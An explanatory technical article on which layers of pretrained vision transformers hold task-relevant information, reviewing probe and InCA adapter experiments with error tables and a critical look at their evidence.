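# Which Layers of a Pretrained Vision Transformer Hold What a Task Needs, and How Adapters on a Frozen Network Find Them

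## How a vision transformer processes an image, and how a frozen one is tested

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes all the lists together through a stack of similar layers. Laboratories train such networks once, on millions or billions of images, and publish them. Others then use them for tasks that were not part of the training, such as recognising car models or sorting satellite photographs by land use. The method that takes the least computation is to leave the network unchanged and train a small classifier on the numbers from its last layer. But every layer produces numbers of the same shape, so a classifier can be trained on any layer's output. Researchers have therefore attached small classifiers to all the layers of a trained network to find out at what depth it holds the information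 a given task needs.

### One image through ViT-B/16

The vision transformer comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which applied the transformer, by then standard for text, to images with as few changes as possible. ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size with patches 16 pixels on a side. It splits a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph into 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 patches, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned matrix maps those values to 768 new ones, which form the patch's *token*. (The two numbers happen to match at this size; the "Large" model, ViT-L/16, maps the same 768 values to 1,024.) The network adds a learned position vector to each token, because nothing else records where the patch was in the image. It also puts a *CLS token* (short for "class") at the front, which starts as the same learned vector for every image and ends up as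 a summary of the whole image. The input is therefore 197 tokens of 768 numbers each, and the shape stays the same through every layer.

Twelve blocks follow, also called layers. Writing $z_{\ell}$ for all the tokens after block $\ell$, each block computes

$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(z_{\ell-1})), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{Norm}(z'_\ell)).$$

Attention gives each token a weighted mixture of what all the tokens contain, and only attention moves information between tokens. ViT-B runs twelve attention heads in parallel, each computing its own mixture. The feedforward network (FFN) then processes each token separately. It widens the token from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function, and narrows the result back to 768.

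A classifier can take its input from any operation in a block, so each operation needs a name. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) divides each block into eight modules, in this order: a normalization (LN1), the attention, the addition of its output to the running total (RC1, for "residual connection"), another normalization (LN2), the widening linear map (FC1), the nonlinear activation (Act), the narrowing linear map (FC2), and a final addition (RC2). Only the outputs of FC1 and Act have the wider, 3,072-number format.

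Because every block adds its output to what it received, the last block's output is a plain sum:

$$z_{12} = z_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} (a_\ell + f_\ell),$$

where $a_\ell$ and $f_\ell$ are the contributions of block $\ell$'s attention and feedforward network. This running sum is the *residual stream*. "The representation at layer 7" usually means its value after block 7, that is, the RC2 output.

Larger models have more blocks, with 24 in ViT-L, 32 in ViT-H and 40 in the largest networks discussed below. Comparing layers across these models requires *relative depth*, a layer's position as a percentage of the total number of blocks. Odonnat and colleagues round 60% depth to the seventh block of a 12-block model and the fourteenth of a 24-block one.

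### Five ways of pretraining

The architecture says nothing about what the network learns. That depends on the pretraining task, and five kinds matter for the experiments on depth.

Supervised training uses human or automatic labels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet-21k (14 million images in 21,000 classes) and on a larger in-house Google collection, with a classifier attached to the final CLS token.

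*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presents CLIP, which learns from captions instead of labels. An image network and a text network train together on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity between each image's vector and its own caption's vector and lowers it for the N² − N wrong pairings. N is 32,768, so each image is compared with 32,767 wrong captions.

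Self-distillation needs neither labels nor text. In *DINOv2* (2023), a "student" network and a "teacher" network receive different crops of one image, and the student learns to predict the teacher's output from its own CLS token. The teacher is a moving average of the student's past weights. A second loss trains the student to predict the teacher's output for individual patches masked out of the student's input. *DINOv3* (2025) keeps both losses and scales the network to 6.7 billion parameters. The core of its training data is a curated set of 1.7 billion images from public Instagram posts.

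He, Chen and colleagues (2021) use masked reconstruction in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, usually abbreviated MAE. The method removes 75% of the patches at random, so the network processes 49 of the 196, and a small decoder fills in the missing pixels. The decoder is discarded after training.

Autoregressive prediction applies the training method of language models to images. *Multimodal Autoregressive Pre-training of Large Vision Encoders* (Fini, Shukor and colleagues, 2024) describes AIMv2, in which a decoder on top of the vision network predicts each image patch from the patches before it and then predicts the caption word by word.

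These methods apply their training loss in different places. Supervised training and CLIP apply it to one summary vector at the top of the network. The DINO models apply it to both the CLS token and the patches. MAE and AIMv2 apply no loss to a summary vector, and AIMv2 has no CLS token.

### Probes and adapters

A *frozen backbone* is a pretrained network whose weights stay fixed while something small trains on its activations, the numbers its layers produce. The simplest thing to train is a *linear probe*. It takes a feature vector $h$ from the network and computes

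$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ has one row per class, $b$ one constant per class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. For ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes and ViT-B's 768 features that makes 769,000 trainable numbers, against 86 million in the backbone. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such probes to thermometers, which take a reading at many places without changing what they measure. They also pointed out a practical virtue: fitting $W$ and $b$ is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. And it is cheap. The backbone runs over each image once, and the probe then trains on the stored features, which in their setup it could read sixty times faster than the network could compute them.

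A layer produces 197 vectors, however, and the probe takes one. Common practice is to use either the CLS token or the average of the 196 patch tokens. Both are crude, since the average gives a patch of sky the same weight as a patch of the bird. An *attentive probe* learns the weights. In its simplest form it has a trained query vector $q$ and a trained matrix $V$, and it pools the patch tokens $x_1, \dots, x_{196}$ as

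$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot x_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot x_j)}, \qquad h = \sum_i a_i V x_i,$$

before passing $h$ to a linear classifier. Set $q$ to zero and $V$ to the identity and the plain average comes back. Practical versions use several queries, each of which supplies a part of $h$.

*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares linear and attentive probes on ImageNet. The figures below are for Large-size networks, with both probes reading the last layer. The attentive probe has about twice as many trainable parameters as the linear one.

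| Pretraining | Linear probe (%) | Attentive probe (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 76.0 | 79.3 | 3.3 |
| CLIP | 82.3 | 83.4 | 1.1 |
| AIMv2 (patch average for the linear probe) | 84.8 | 85.9 | 1.1 |
| DINOv2 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 0.4 |
| DINOv3 | 86.6 | 87.1 | 0.5 |

The models in these rows were trained on very different amounts of data, so only the gain within each row means much. MAE gains the most, and the gain is far larger in its Base size, from 67.7% to 75.6%. This fits the idea that a method with no loss on a summary vector leaves its information spread over the patches, where a linear probe on one token misses it. The fit is loose, because AIMv2 also has no such loss and gains no more than CLIP. A probe's score depends on both the layer and the probe, so a low score may only mean that the probe was too weak.

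Probes of either kind are *reading adapters*, small trained modules that take a layer's activations as input and feed nothing back into the network. *Your representations are in the network* (Dukler, Achille and colleagues, 2023) introduces InCA, a method that relies on this isolation to train many adapters at once on different layers of one network, each with its own loss, without backpropagating through the backbone.

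The word "adapter" more often refers to an *inserted adapter*, which sits inside the frozen network. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) puts two in every layer of a text model. Each computes $x + U\sigma(Dx)$, where $D$ shrinks the token $x$ to a few numbers, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $U$ expands the result back to the token's original size. $D$ and $U$ start close to zero, so the adapter at first passes its input through almost unchanged. Training the adapter then changes the input to all later layers.

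This difference determines what an experiment can show. If a reading adapter on block 4 of ViT-B/16 does well on a task, the pretrained network already had the needed information at block 4, in a form the adapter could use. If an adapter inserted at block 4 improves performance, the improvement may well come from how blocks 5 to 12 process the changed inputs, which the pretrained network would never have given them.

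### One probe per layer

To find a task's *layer profile*, researchers train a separate probe on each of the twelve blocks and plot each probe's accuracy on held-out test images against block number. Dukler and colleagues call this curve a signature. *DINOv3* includes profiles for its 40-block network. Accuracy on ImageNet classification rises smoothly through the last block, while performance on depth estimation, object tracking and matching points on 3D objects peaks around block 32. These peaks are only slightly better than the results from the last layer, which the paper calls "a good default choice".

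Why should accuracy change with depth at all, and in which direction? Information theory has an answer that sounds paradoxical. Each block computes its output from the previous block's output and from nothing else. Whatever a block's output reveals about the label $Y$ must therefore have been present in its input. This is the *data processing inequality*:

$$I(Y; z_{\ell+1}) \le I(Y; z_\ell),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A later layer can never contain more information about the label than an earlier one. By this measure nothing beats the raw pixels.

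A linear probe on raw pixels is a poor way to classify images, and Alain and Bengio explain why by printing an image file of a lion as both a photograph and a page of hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to escape only from the photograph. A layer profile shows how easily a particular kind of reader, such as a linear probe, can use the information at each layer. Later work calls this usable information.

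The inequality applies to all 197 tokens taken together, but a probe reads only one vector, either the CLS token or the average of the patch tokens. Before the first block, the CLS token is identical for every image, so it contains no information about the image until attention brings some in from the patches. The patch average starts with almost as little, because at the input it depends only on the pixel-by-pixel mean of the 196 patches, which is a single 16-by-16 tile. Some rise at the start of the profile is therefore guaranteed with either vector.

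### How the last layer became the default

Before vision transformers existed, Alain and Bengio probed convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the image. In ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a probe on the input got 99% of validation images wrong. The error was 88% after the third of sixteen residual blocks, 51% after the thirteenth, and 31% after the last. It rose only once, by one percentage point. Error also fell smoothly with depth in Inception v3, another ImageNet network, although its early layers were so large that each probe used only 1,000 randomly chosen features.

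They found this regularity surprising because the training loss acts directly only on the last layer. It forces that layer to make the classes linearly separable, and any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network with random weights. Improvement with depth is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a network has learned anything.

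The more serious limit is that the probes predicted the same classes the networks were trained on. Alain and Bengio noted that one could fit probes to other labels, but they did not do this in their experiments. Their curves show how well a probe on each layer does at the network's own task, where the last layer should do best. Odonnat and colleagues observe that the last layer need not be best in a model meant for many tasks.

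The habit of reading features from the last layer carried over to vision transformers, partly because of their architecture. To move a vision transformer to a new task, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced the classifier on the final CLS token with a new one in the same place. Models are also easier to compare when everyone reads features from the same place. *DINOv2* justifies linear evaluation by its simplicity and reproducibility, while conceding that the classes may not be linearly separable. The linear evaluation in *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) still follows the standard protocol, using averaged patch tokens from the last layer. The attentive probe in the AIMv2 paper is more powerful than a linear one, but it also gets only last-layer features.

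The standard linear probe relies on the assumption that the final CLS token holds everything the new task needs, as Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Final Layer*. The DINOv2 evaluations had already relaxed this assumption by concatenating the CLS tokens of several late layers. Dukler and colleagues used features from layers throughout a frozen network and found that an intermediate layer often worked better than the last on the harder datasets.

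## Adapters on every block of a frozen ViT-L/16: the InCA experiment

Recognising a person requires a network to ignore pose, while estimating pose requires it to ignore who the person is. From such examples, Dukler, Achille and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Introspective Cross-Attention Probing for Lightweight Transfer of Pre-trained Models*, the first version of *Your representations are in the network*, that a network's last layers cannot suit every task, although earlier layers may still hold the information the last ones have dropped. Searching the layers would find that information, but training classifiers one after another on a large network takes a long time, so InCA (Introspective Cross-Attention) trains them all together.

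### One training step

The main experiment uses the 24-block ViT-L/16. Its pretraining was supervised, on the labels of ImageNet-21k, with a recipe called DeiT III. A batch of images goes through the frozen network once. On the way, the program saves the tokens $z_m$ that leave each chosen layer $m$ and detaches them from the record of operations that backpropagation would need. Each saved activation goes to its own adapter, which computes

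$$a_i = \frac{\exp\langle W_Q q,\, W_K z_m^i\rangle}{\sum_j \exp\langle W_Q q,\, W_K z_m^j\rangle}, \qquad v_m = \sum_i a_i W_V z_m^i, \qquad \hat{y}_m = \mathrm{head}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_m)).$$

Here $i$ and $j$ run over the layer's tokens, and "head" is a linear classifier. Training adjusts the classifier, the normalization, the three matrices and the query vector $q$. The operation is called *cross*-attention because its single query is the same for every image, whereas the backbone's own attention computes its queries from the image's tokens.

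Since $\langle W_Q q, W_K z\rangle = \langle q^*, z\rangle$ with $q^* = W_K^\top W_Q q$, the query and two of the matrices reduce to one vector, $q^*$, that is the same for every input. An InCA adapter with a single attention head is the attentive probe of the previous section with a normalization before the classifier. With several heads, each head has its own $q^*$ and can pick out a different kind of token. Dukler and colleagues report that more heads gave better accuracy. One adapter has roughly four million parameters, about 1.3% as many as the backbone.

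The training loss is the sum of the adapters' separate losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots) = \sum_m \ell(y, \hat{y}_m), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_m} = \frac{\partial \ell(y, \hat{y}_m)}{\partial \theta_m}.$$

Each parameter appears in only one term of the loss, so the other terms drop out of its gradient. A single backward call therefore gives each adapter the gradient it would get if trained alone. For an experiment on depth, this independence matters more than the speed. In InCA, the score at block 15 depends only on that block's pretrained output and one small module. If the adapters shared parameters, or if their gradients changed the backbone, the score would also depend on the adapters at other blocks.

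### What 26 adapters cost

For ViT-L/16, Dukler and colleagues read thirteen activations from the upper half of the network, which would match the inputs to the last twelve blocks plus the final output. They trained one adapter on each activation at each of two learning rates, 0.0001 and 0.0003, for a total of 26 adapters.

By a rough count of multiplications, training all 26 adapters together, including their backward passes, adds about a third to the computation of one forward pass through the frozen backbone. In a ViT-L block, each of the 197 tokens has a query, so every head computes 197² = 38,809 attention weights, and a wide feedforward network follows. An adapter's head computes only 197 weights, with no feedforward network after it, so one adapter's forward pass takes under 1% of the computation of the backbone's. Full fine-tuning instead adds a backward pass through the whole backbone,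 which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

The measured times agree. On an Nvidia T4 GPU, with a dataset of 200 bird species (CUB-200), one InCA run took 2.0 hours. Training with two learning rates together took 2.4 hours, while training them separately would take 4.0. The comparison method, VPT-Deep, inserts trained tokens at every layer and so has to backpropagate through the backbone. It took 5.8 hours per run, and 139.6 hours for the 24 settings tried in tuning. Most of the difference in total time comes from those 24 settings, so it is fairer to compare the methods by time per run, where VPT-Deep took about three times as long.

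Memory is a tighter limit than time. Computing a gradient for any layer requires keeping the activations of every layer after it until the backward pass. InCA doesn't backpropagate through the backbone, so it doesn't need to keep the backbone's activations for this purpose. Dukler and colleagues fit 40 adapters on a ViT-G/14, which has 1.9 billion parameters, into the memory of one V100 GPU. Methods that backpropagate through the backbone ran out of memory on anything larger than ViT-B/16.

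Like Alain and Bengio's linear probes, the adapters can also train on stored activations. Write $C_{PT}$ for the cost of one pass of the backbone over the training set, $C_A$ for one epoch of adapter training, and $T$ for the number of epochs. Saving the activations to disk in a first stage, and training the adapters on the saved copies in a second, changes the cost from

$$(C_{PT} + C_A)\,T \quad \text{to} \quad C_{PT} + C_A\,T.$$

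Each of the thirty epochs then takes about five seconds per thousand images, so a dataset of 6,667 images (the size of the Aircraft training set) needs about 17 minutes of adapter training. However, the stored tokens for thirteen layers and 6,667 images take up about 35 gigabytes, at about 0.4 megabytes per layer per image in 16-bit precision. The adapters also no longer get a fresh random crop in every epoch, because the backbone processes only one version of each image.

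Because the backbone stays the same, one pass through it can also serve several tasks. On a benchmark of five tasks (flowers, paintings, sketches, cars and birds), running the backbone with all five adapters took 1.13 times as long as running the backbone alone, while five fine-tuned networks take five times as long. InCA's average error across the five tasks was 9.8%, against 10.5% for full fine-tuning.

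### Results on eleven tasks

The main comparison covers eleven image classification datasets. All the adapters trained for thirty epochs on 224-pixel images, with random crops but without the stronger augmentations that often raise accuracy. For full fine-tuning, Dukler and colleagues looked for a good learning rate on five of the datasets, then tried that rate and its double. The table gives the percentage of test images each method got wrong. "Best adapter" is the one selected from the 26, and "last-layer adapter" is the same kind of adapter reading only the final output.

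| Task | Full fine-tuning | Best adapter | Last-layer adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (aircraft variants) | 14.9 | 15.6 | 21.9 |
| Herbarium (pressed plants) | 18.8 | 21.1 | 24.6 |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 8.1 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| Flood Depth (photographs of floods) | 18.9 | 17.1 | 19.6 |
| DTD (textures) | 18.2 | 17.2 | 18.4 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 9.1 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| EuroSAT (land use from satellites) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
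| Stanford Dogs (breeds) | 5.9 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Oxford Flowers (species) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| MIT-67 (indoor scenes) | 10.4 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| **Mean** | **10.0** | **9.8** | **11.5** |

The best adapter had a lower error than full fine-tuning on eight of the eleven tasks. Its error was higher on Herbarium, by 2.3 points, and on Aircraft and EuroSAT, by at most one point each.

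Using the best layer instead of the last lowers the error by less than two points on average, but the gain varies widely across datasets. The error falls from 21.9% to 15.6% on Aircraft, from 9.4% to 8.7% on CUB-200, and not at all on MIT-67. Aircraft, Herbarium, Cars and Flood Depth account for about four fifths of the total gain.

Aircraft and CUB-200 both require fine distinctions within one general category, so fineness alone does not determine whether the last layer is good enough. A more likely reason is that ImageNet has many labels for birds and dog breeds but very few for types of aircraft. Training on those labels requires the network to keep details about birds through its last layer, but not the details that separate one airliner from another. The table is consistent with this explanation but does not test it, because the experiment did not vary the pretraining labels.

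### How much chance could contribute

Taking the best of 26 adapters would flatter InCA if the test images decided which adapter was best. Suppose that all 26 were equally good. Their test scores would still differ by luck, and the best of 26 independent scores lies about two standard errors better than the average. The standard Aircraft test set has 3,333 images, so an error rate of 15.6% carries a standard error of

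$$\sqrt{0.156 \times 0.844 / 3333} \approx 0.6 \text{ percentage points.}$$

Picking the best adapter on the test set could then lower the reported error by up to about 1.2 points. The real effect would be smaller, since the adapters tend to get the same images wrong.

Dukler and colleagues state that they did not do this for the eleven-task table. They chose each dataset's adapter by cross-validation within the training set, then retrained it on all the training data. They give no further details in their implementation appendix, such as the number of folds. They also don't mention the extra training for cross-validation in their published compute figures, though one forward pass could presumably serve several folds at once.

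The paper gives results by task for this backbone and two others, and the selected adapter is never worse than the last-layer adapter in the 33 comparisons. This is odd, because a layer picked by cross-validation should sometimes do slightly worse on the test set than the last layer, especially on tasks where all the late layers do about equally well. Selecting the layer on the test data would produce this pattern. So would cross-validation that mostly settled on the last layer in close cases, which would fit the seven exact ties. The tables don't contain enough information to distinguish these explanations.

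The selection effect is at most 1.2 points, too small to explain the 6.3-point gap on Aircraft, so it makes little difference to the finding about depth. It matters more for the comparison with fine-tuning, where the margins are small. On DTD, which has 1,880 test images, the best adapter leads fine-tuning by 1.0 point, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points. On Pets the lead is 0.2 points and the standard error is 0.3.

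The paper also gives two different means for what seems to be the same thing. For the same network with the same pretraining, the best adapter's mean is 9.8% in the table by task and 10.2% in the comparison of backbones. One figure is slightly better than fine-tuning's 10.0% and the other slightly worse. Either way, on this backbone, one small adapter at a well-chosen depth does about as well as retraining all 304 million parameters.

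### Layer profiles and the same tasks on other backbones

One run trains an adapter at each of thirteen depths, so it also shows how well each depth works for the task. In Dukler and colleagues' qualitative description, very early layers do badly on most tasks, and middle and later layers do best. Activations taken just after a block's output is added to the residual stream tend to work better than others. Results on Stanford Cars are consistently best with activations from the middle of the network.

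The profiles from the eleven-task experiment cover only the upper half of the backbone, because earlier trials had shown that adapters did poorly on the first layers. This is a sensible way to save computation, and it loses nothing for a task that peaks near the top. For a task that prefers the middle layers, though, the best layer may lie close to the lower edge of the tested range, and the profile cannot show whether accuracy would have been higher just below that edge.

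Higher image resolution helped the best adapter but not the last-layer adapter. When the same DeiT network processed images at 384 pixels instead of 224, the best adapter's mean error fell from 10.2% to 9.2%, while the last-layer adapter's rose from 11.5% to 11.7%. Adapters could evidently use the extra detail from the larger images at intermediate layers, but it no longer helped at the last layer.

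The most striking claim in the paper is that the preferred depth belongs to the task. Dukler and colleagues say that a task tends to do best from about the same region of a network even when the pretraining or the architecture changes. They call this the task's affinity for a range of layers. Their evidence is a comparison of six backbones:

- ViT-L/16 with its original supervised pretraining
- ViT-L/16 with DeiT pretraining
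- the DeiT network at 384 pixels
- CLIP's ViT-L/14
- Swin-L, a transformer that computes attention inside local windows
- ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network

They plot the best layer on each backbone for the Aircraft, MIT-67 and Stanford Cars tasks. Swin-L has 24 blocks, like ViT-L, and they rescaled ConvNeXt's block numbers to the same range.

Three tasks out of eleven is a small sample. We can check more broadly using the per-task errors that the paper lists for three of these backbones. The table below shows how many points the error falls when the best adapter replaces the last-layer adapter.

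| Task | ViT-L/16, DeiT | ViT-L/16, original | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Herbarium | 3.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Stanford Cars | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| Flood Depth | 2.5 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| DTD | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| EuroSAT | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| CUB-200 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
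| MIT-67 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Aircraft, Herbarium and Cars gain at least two points on all three networks, while birds, dogs and flowers gain almost nothing on any of them. So whether a task needs an intermediate layer carries over between networks, at least among these three. The table does not show that the best layer is at the same depth in each network.

Testing more tasks would not fix the weaknesses in that stronger claim. Equal depth means different things in different architectures. Swin-L arranges its 24 blocks in four stages of 2, 2, 18 and 2, and the resolution of its internal image grid drops from each stage to the next, so block 15 in Swin-L need not correspond to block 15 in a plain ViT. The six backbones are also far from independent, since three are ViT-L/16 networks and two of those differ mainly in resolution.

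Most of them had also been trained on ImageNet, as Dukler and colleagues acknowledge, naming CLIP as the exception. If training on ImageNet's labels determines which details survive to the last layer, that would explain why networks trained on those labels agree about Aircraft, and the affinity would depend on the pretraining data as well as the task. In the main text, Dukler and colleagues attribute the preferred depth to the task rather than the pretraining, but in the appendix they suggest that what the networks learn depends more on the pretraining data than on the architecture. Because only one backbone had not been trained on ImageNet, the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

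Work since 2023 has confirmed that late layers are often not the best ones to read. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) identifies distribution shift between pretraining and the task as the main reason deeper layers perform worse. The larger study by Odonnat and colleagues finds that the best depth varies by dataset and that choosing it well helps more as transfer gets harder.

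The near-tie with fine-tuning carries over less well than the advantage of intermediate layers. These are mean errors over the same eleven tasks:

| Backbone and pretraining | Full fine-tuning | Best adapter | Last-layer adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet-21k (DeiT) | 10.0 | 10.2 | 11.5 |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet-21k (original) | 12.0 | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k | 13.0 | 15.9 | 17.5 |
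| ViT-B/16, ALBEF (14 million captioned images) | 13.8 | 13.5 | 14.8 |
| Swin-L, ImageNet-21k | 9.3 | 10.0 | 12.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-21k | 9.4 | 10.7 | 12.5 |
| ResNeXt-101 (3.5 billion Instagram images) | 11.4 | 12.0 | 17.3 |

The best adapter beats the last-layer adapter on every backbone, by 1.3 to 5.3 points. It trails full fine-tuning on six of the seven backbones, usually by less than a point but by 2.9 points on the supervised ViT-B/16. On the other ViT-B/16, which has the same size and design but different pretraining, the adapter slightly beats full fine-tuning. How useful a frozen network is for a new task evidently depends a good deal on how it was trained.

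### Does fine-tuning only bring up what is already there?

Dukler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly brings out representations that the pretrained network already contains, which would explain how a small adapter on a frozen block could match full fine-tuning. They tested this with partial fine-tuning, in which they froze blocks 1 to $m-1$ of the DeiT-pretrained ViT-L/16 and trained blocks $m$ to 24 together with a new classifier. They repeated this for different freeze points $m$ to get a curve of test accuracy against the number of trained blocks.

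The curves rise as more blocks are allowed to train, then flatten at roughly the layer that the task's best InCA adapter reads. If that adapter reads the output of block 19, for example, training blocks 20 to 24 should give about the same accuracy as training the whole network. Tasks whose best adapter reads a later layer need fewer trainable blocks before their curves flatten. The proposed explanation is that accuracy improves until the trainable blocks reach down to the useful representation, at which point they can learn to pass it to the classifier.

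This is a good experiment because the two measurements could easily have disagreed. The adapter result comes from a frozen network, while partial fine-tuning changes the network's weights. But the agreement is visual, between the position of a bend in a curve and a vertical line, and Dukler and colleagues don't quantify it.

A curve that flattens at block 19 shows only that blocks 20 to 24, once trainable, can get from block 19's output whatever the whole network could have got. That output may not yet hold the finished features. Five blocks of a ViT-L have about 63 million parameters, some sixteen times as many as an InCA adapter, and can compute many features that the output lacks. By the data processing inequality, for example, the raw pixels also contain everything needed, and 24 trainable blocks can work from them.

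The adapter's own score is the stronger evidence, because a single attention step and a linear classifier can do little to build new features. The conclusion therefore holds for the tasks where the adapter matches fine-tuning, which is nearly all of them on the DeiT network.

The same agreement could have another cause. Tasks far from the pretraining data may need both an earlier layer for the adapter and more trainable blocks for fine-tuning, because more of the upper network is unsuitable for them. The two measurements would then agree across tasks whether fine-tuning recovers old features or makes new ones. Partial fine-tuning shows where the pretrained network stops being useful, but not which features the retrained blocks learn.

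The inference is less secure where the adapter falls short of full fine-tuning. On ConvNeXt-B, full fine-tuning gets 10.5% of Aircraft images wrong, and the best adapter 17.9%. The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-B has the lowest error of the three fine-tuned networks on this task, well below the DeiT ViT-L/16 at 14.9%, so fine-tuning clearly found something useful. No adapter at any of the depths tried came near its accuracy. Fine-tuning also beats the adapter on Herbarium for all three networks with published per-task results, by 2.3 points on the DeiT network, 5.7 on ConvNeXt and 6.6 on the original ViT-L/16. In the five-task benchmark, the adapter does worse than fine-tuning on sketches, with 16.8% error against 14.4%, and better or nearly as well on the other four tasks.

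These gaps may mean that fine-tuning created features. But the frozen network could also already hold the information in a form that one attention layer cannot extract, or spread over several layers, when each adapter reads only one. Dukler and colleagues say that their adapter suits transformers especially well, which could explain part of the gap on ConvNeXt. It cannot explain the gap on Herbarium with the original ViT-L/16, which is a plain transformer.

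In a later experiment, Odonnat and colleagues put linear probes on the layers of a supervised ViT-B before and after fine-tuning on four datasets: Flowers, CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), and two corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, one with altered contrast and one with speckle noise. Before fine-tuning, the last layer did well on the datasets closest to the pretraining data, and intermediate layers did best on the corrupted images. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily up to the last layer on all four datasets. Either bringing existing information up to the last layer or building new features in the upper blocks would produce this change, since the training loss rewards whatever makes the classes separable at the top.

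*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can learn a feature that was absent from pretraining while leaving the pretrained features intact. The proof is for two-layer networks, so it does not establish how often this happens in a 24-block transformer pretrained on millions of photographs.

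## How much of the result comes from the probe

Each error rate in the InCA experiment depends on both the layer and the adapter trained on it. To measure the adapter's effect, Dukler and colleagues also trained a linear probe and a three-layer feedforward network (an MLP) on the frozen ViT-L/16. On Aircraft, the lowest error at any layer was 50.6% for the linear probe, 36.8% for the MLP and 15.6% for the cross-attention adapter.

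The table gives the test error in percent at each reader's best layer, with the error at the last layer in brackets.

| Task | Linear probe | Three-layer MLP | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 50.6 (67.4) | 36.8 (47.4) | 15.6 (21.9) |
| Stanford Cars | 29.2 (47.2) | 20.8 (31.4) | 7.7 (10.2) |
| Herbarium | 32.6 (39.8) | 29.5 (36.4) | 21.1 (24.6) |
| CUB-200 | 16.2 (16.2) | 13.9 (13.9) | 8.7 (9.4) |
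| MIT-67 | 9.7 (10.5) | 10.1 (11.2) | 9.0 (9.0) |
| Stanford Dogs | 5.3 (5.3) | 5.7 (5.7) | 5.4 (5.8) |
| **Mean of all eleven tasks** | **17.2 (21.9)** | **14.5 (17.7)** | **9.8 (11.5)** |

The 15.6% error is the most informative of the three Aircraft figures about the network, because it means that some layer held enough to name the right variant for 84.4% of the test images, in a form that one attention step and a linear classifier could use. The linear probe's 50.6% error shows only that a linear rule could not get at that information. The MLP can draw curved boundaries between classes, which cut the error by 14 points. Cross-attention cut it by 35 points with fewer than half as many parameters as the MLP (1.3% of the backbone's number, against 2.8%), so size cannot explain its advantage. More likely, it does better because it chooses among the tokens before combining them, whereas the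 usual classifier receives them already averaged.

Some of the gap may come from training. The linear probe was trained for thirty epochs with a choice of two learning rates, and might have done better with a wider search. But a large gap also appears after a wide search. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* reports 90 epochs of training and a search over about fifty learning rates, and its attentive probe still classified 61.2% of Aircraft images correctly, compared with 41.7% for a linear probe. Both probes read the last layer of a ViT-B pretrained with masked reconstruction (MAE).

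The choice of probe also affects what the experiment seems to show about depth. On Aircraft, moving from the last layer to the best one lowers the linear probe's error by 16.8 points and the cross-attention adapter's by 6.3. Linear probes alone would therefore greatly overstate how much task information is lost by the last layer. They can also understate the loss. On ConvNeXt-B, the linear probe did no better on Aircraft at any other layer than at the last (54.7% error), while the cross-attention adapter's error fell from 23.1% at the last layer to 17.9% at an intermediate one.

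These comparisons use each probe's best layer, and the three layers may differ. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* compares both probes more cleanly, on the same four blocks of the MAE ViT-B. The figures are ImageNet accuracy.

| Block | Linear probe (%) | Attentive probe (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45.8 | 69.6 | 23.8 |
| 9 | 64.5 | 75.4 | 10.9 |
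| 10 | 66.2 | 75.9 | 9.7 |
| 12 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 7.9 |

With the linear probe, accuracy rises by 22 points between block 6 and block 12, and the last block is best. With the attentive probe, it rises by 6 points, is nearly flat from block 9, and peaks at block 10. The peak is weak evidence that block 10 is best, because its 0.3-point margin is not much more than the sampling error on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, but the flattening is clear. By block 9, the network has produced nearly everything the attentive probe can use for this task, and a good part of the linear probe's later improvement comes from the last blocks gathering that information into one vector.

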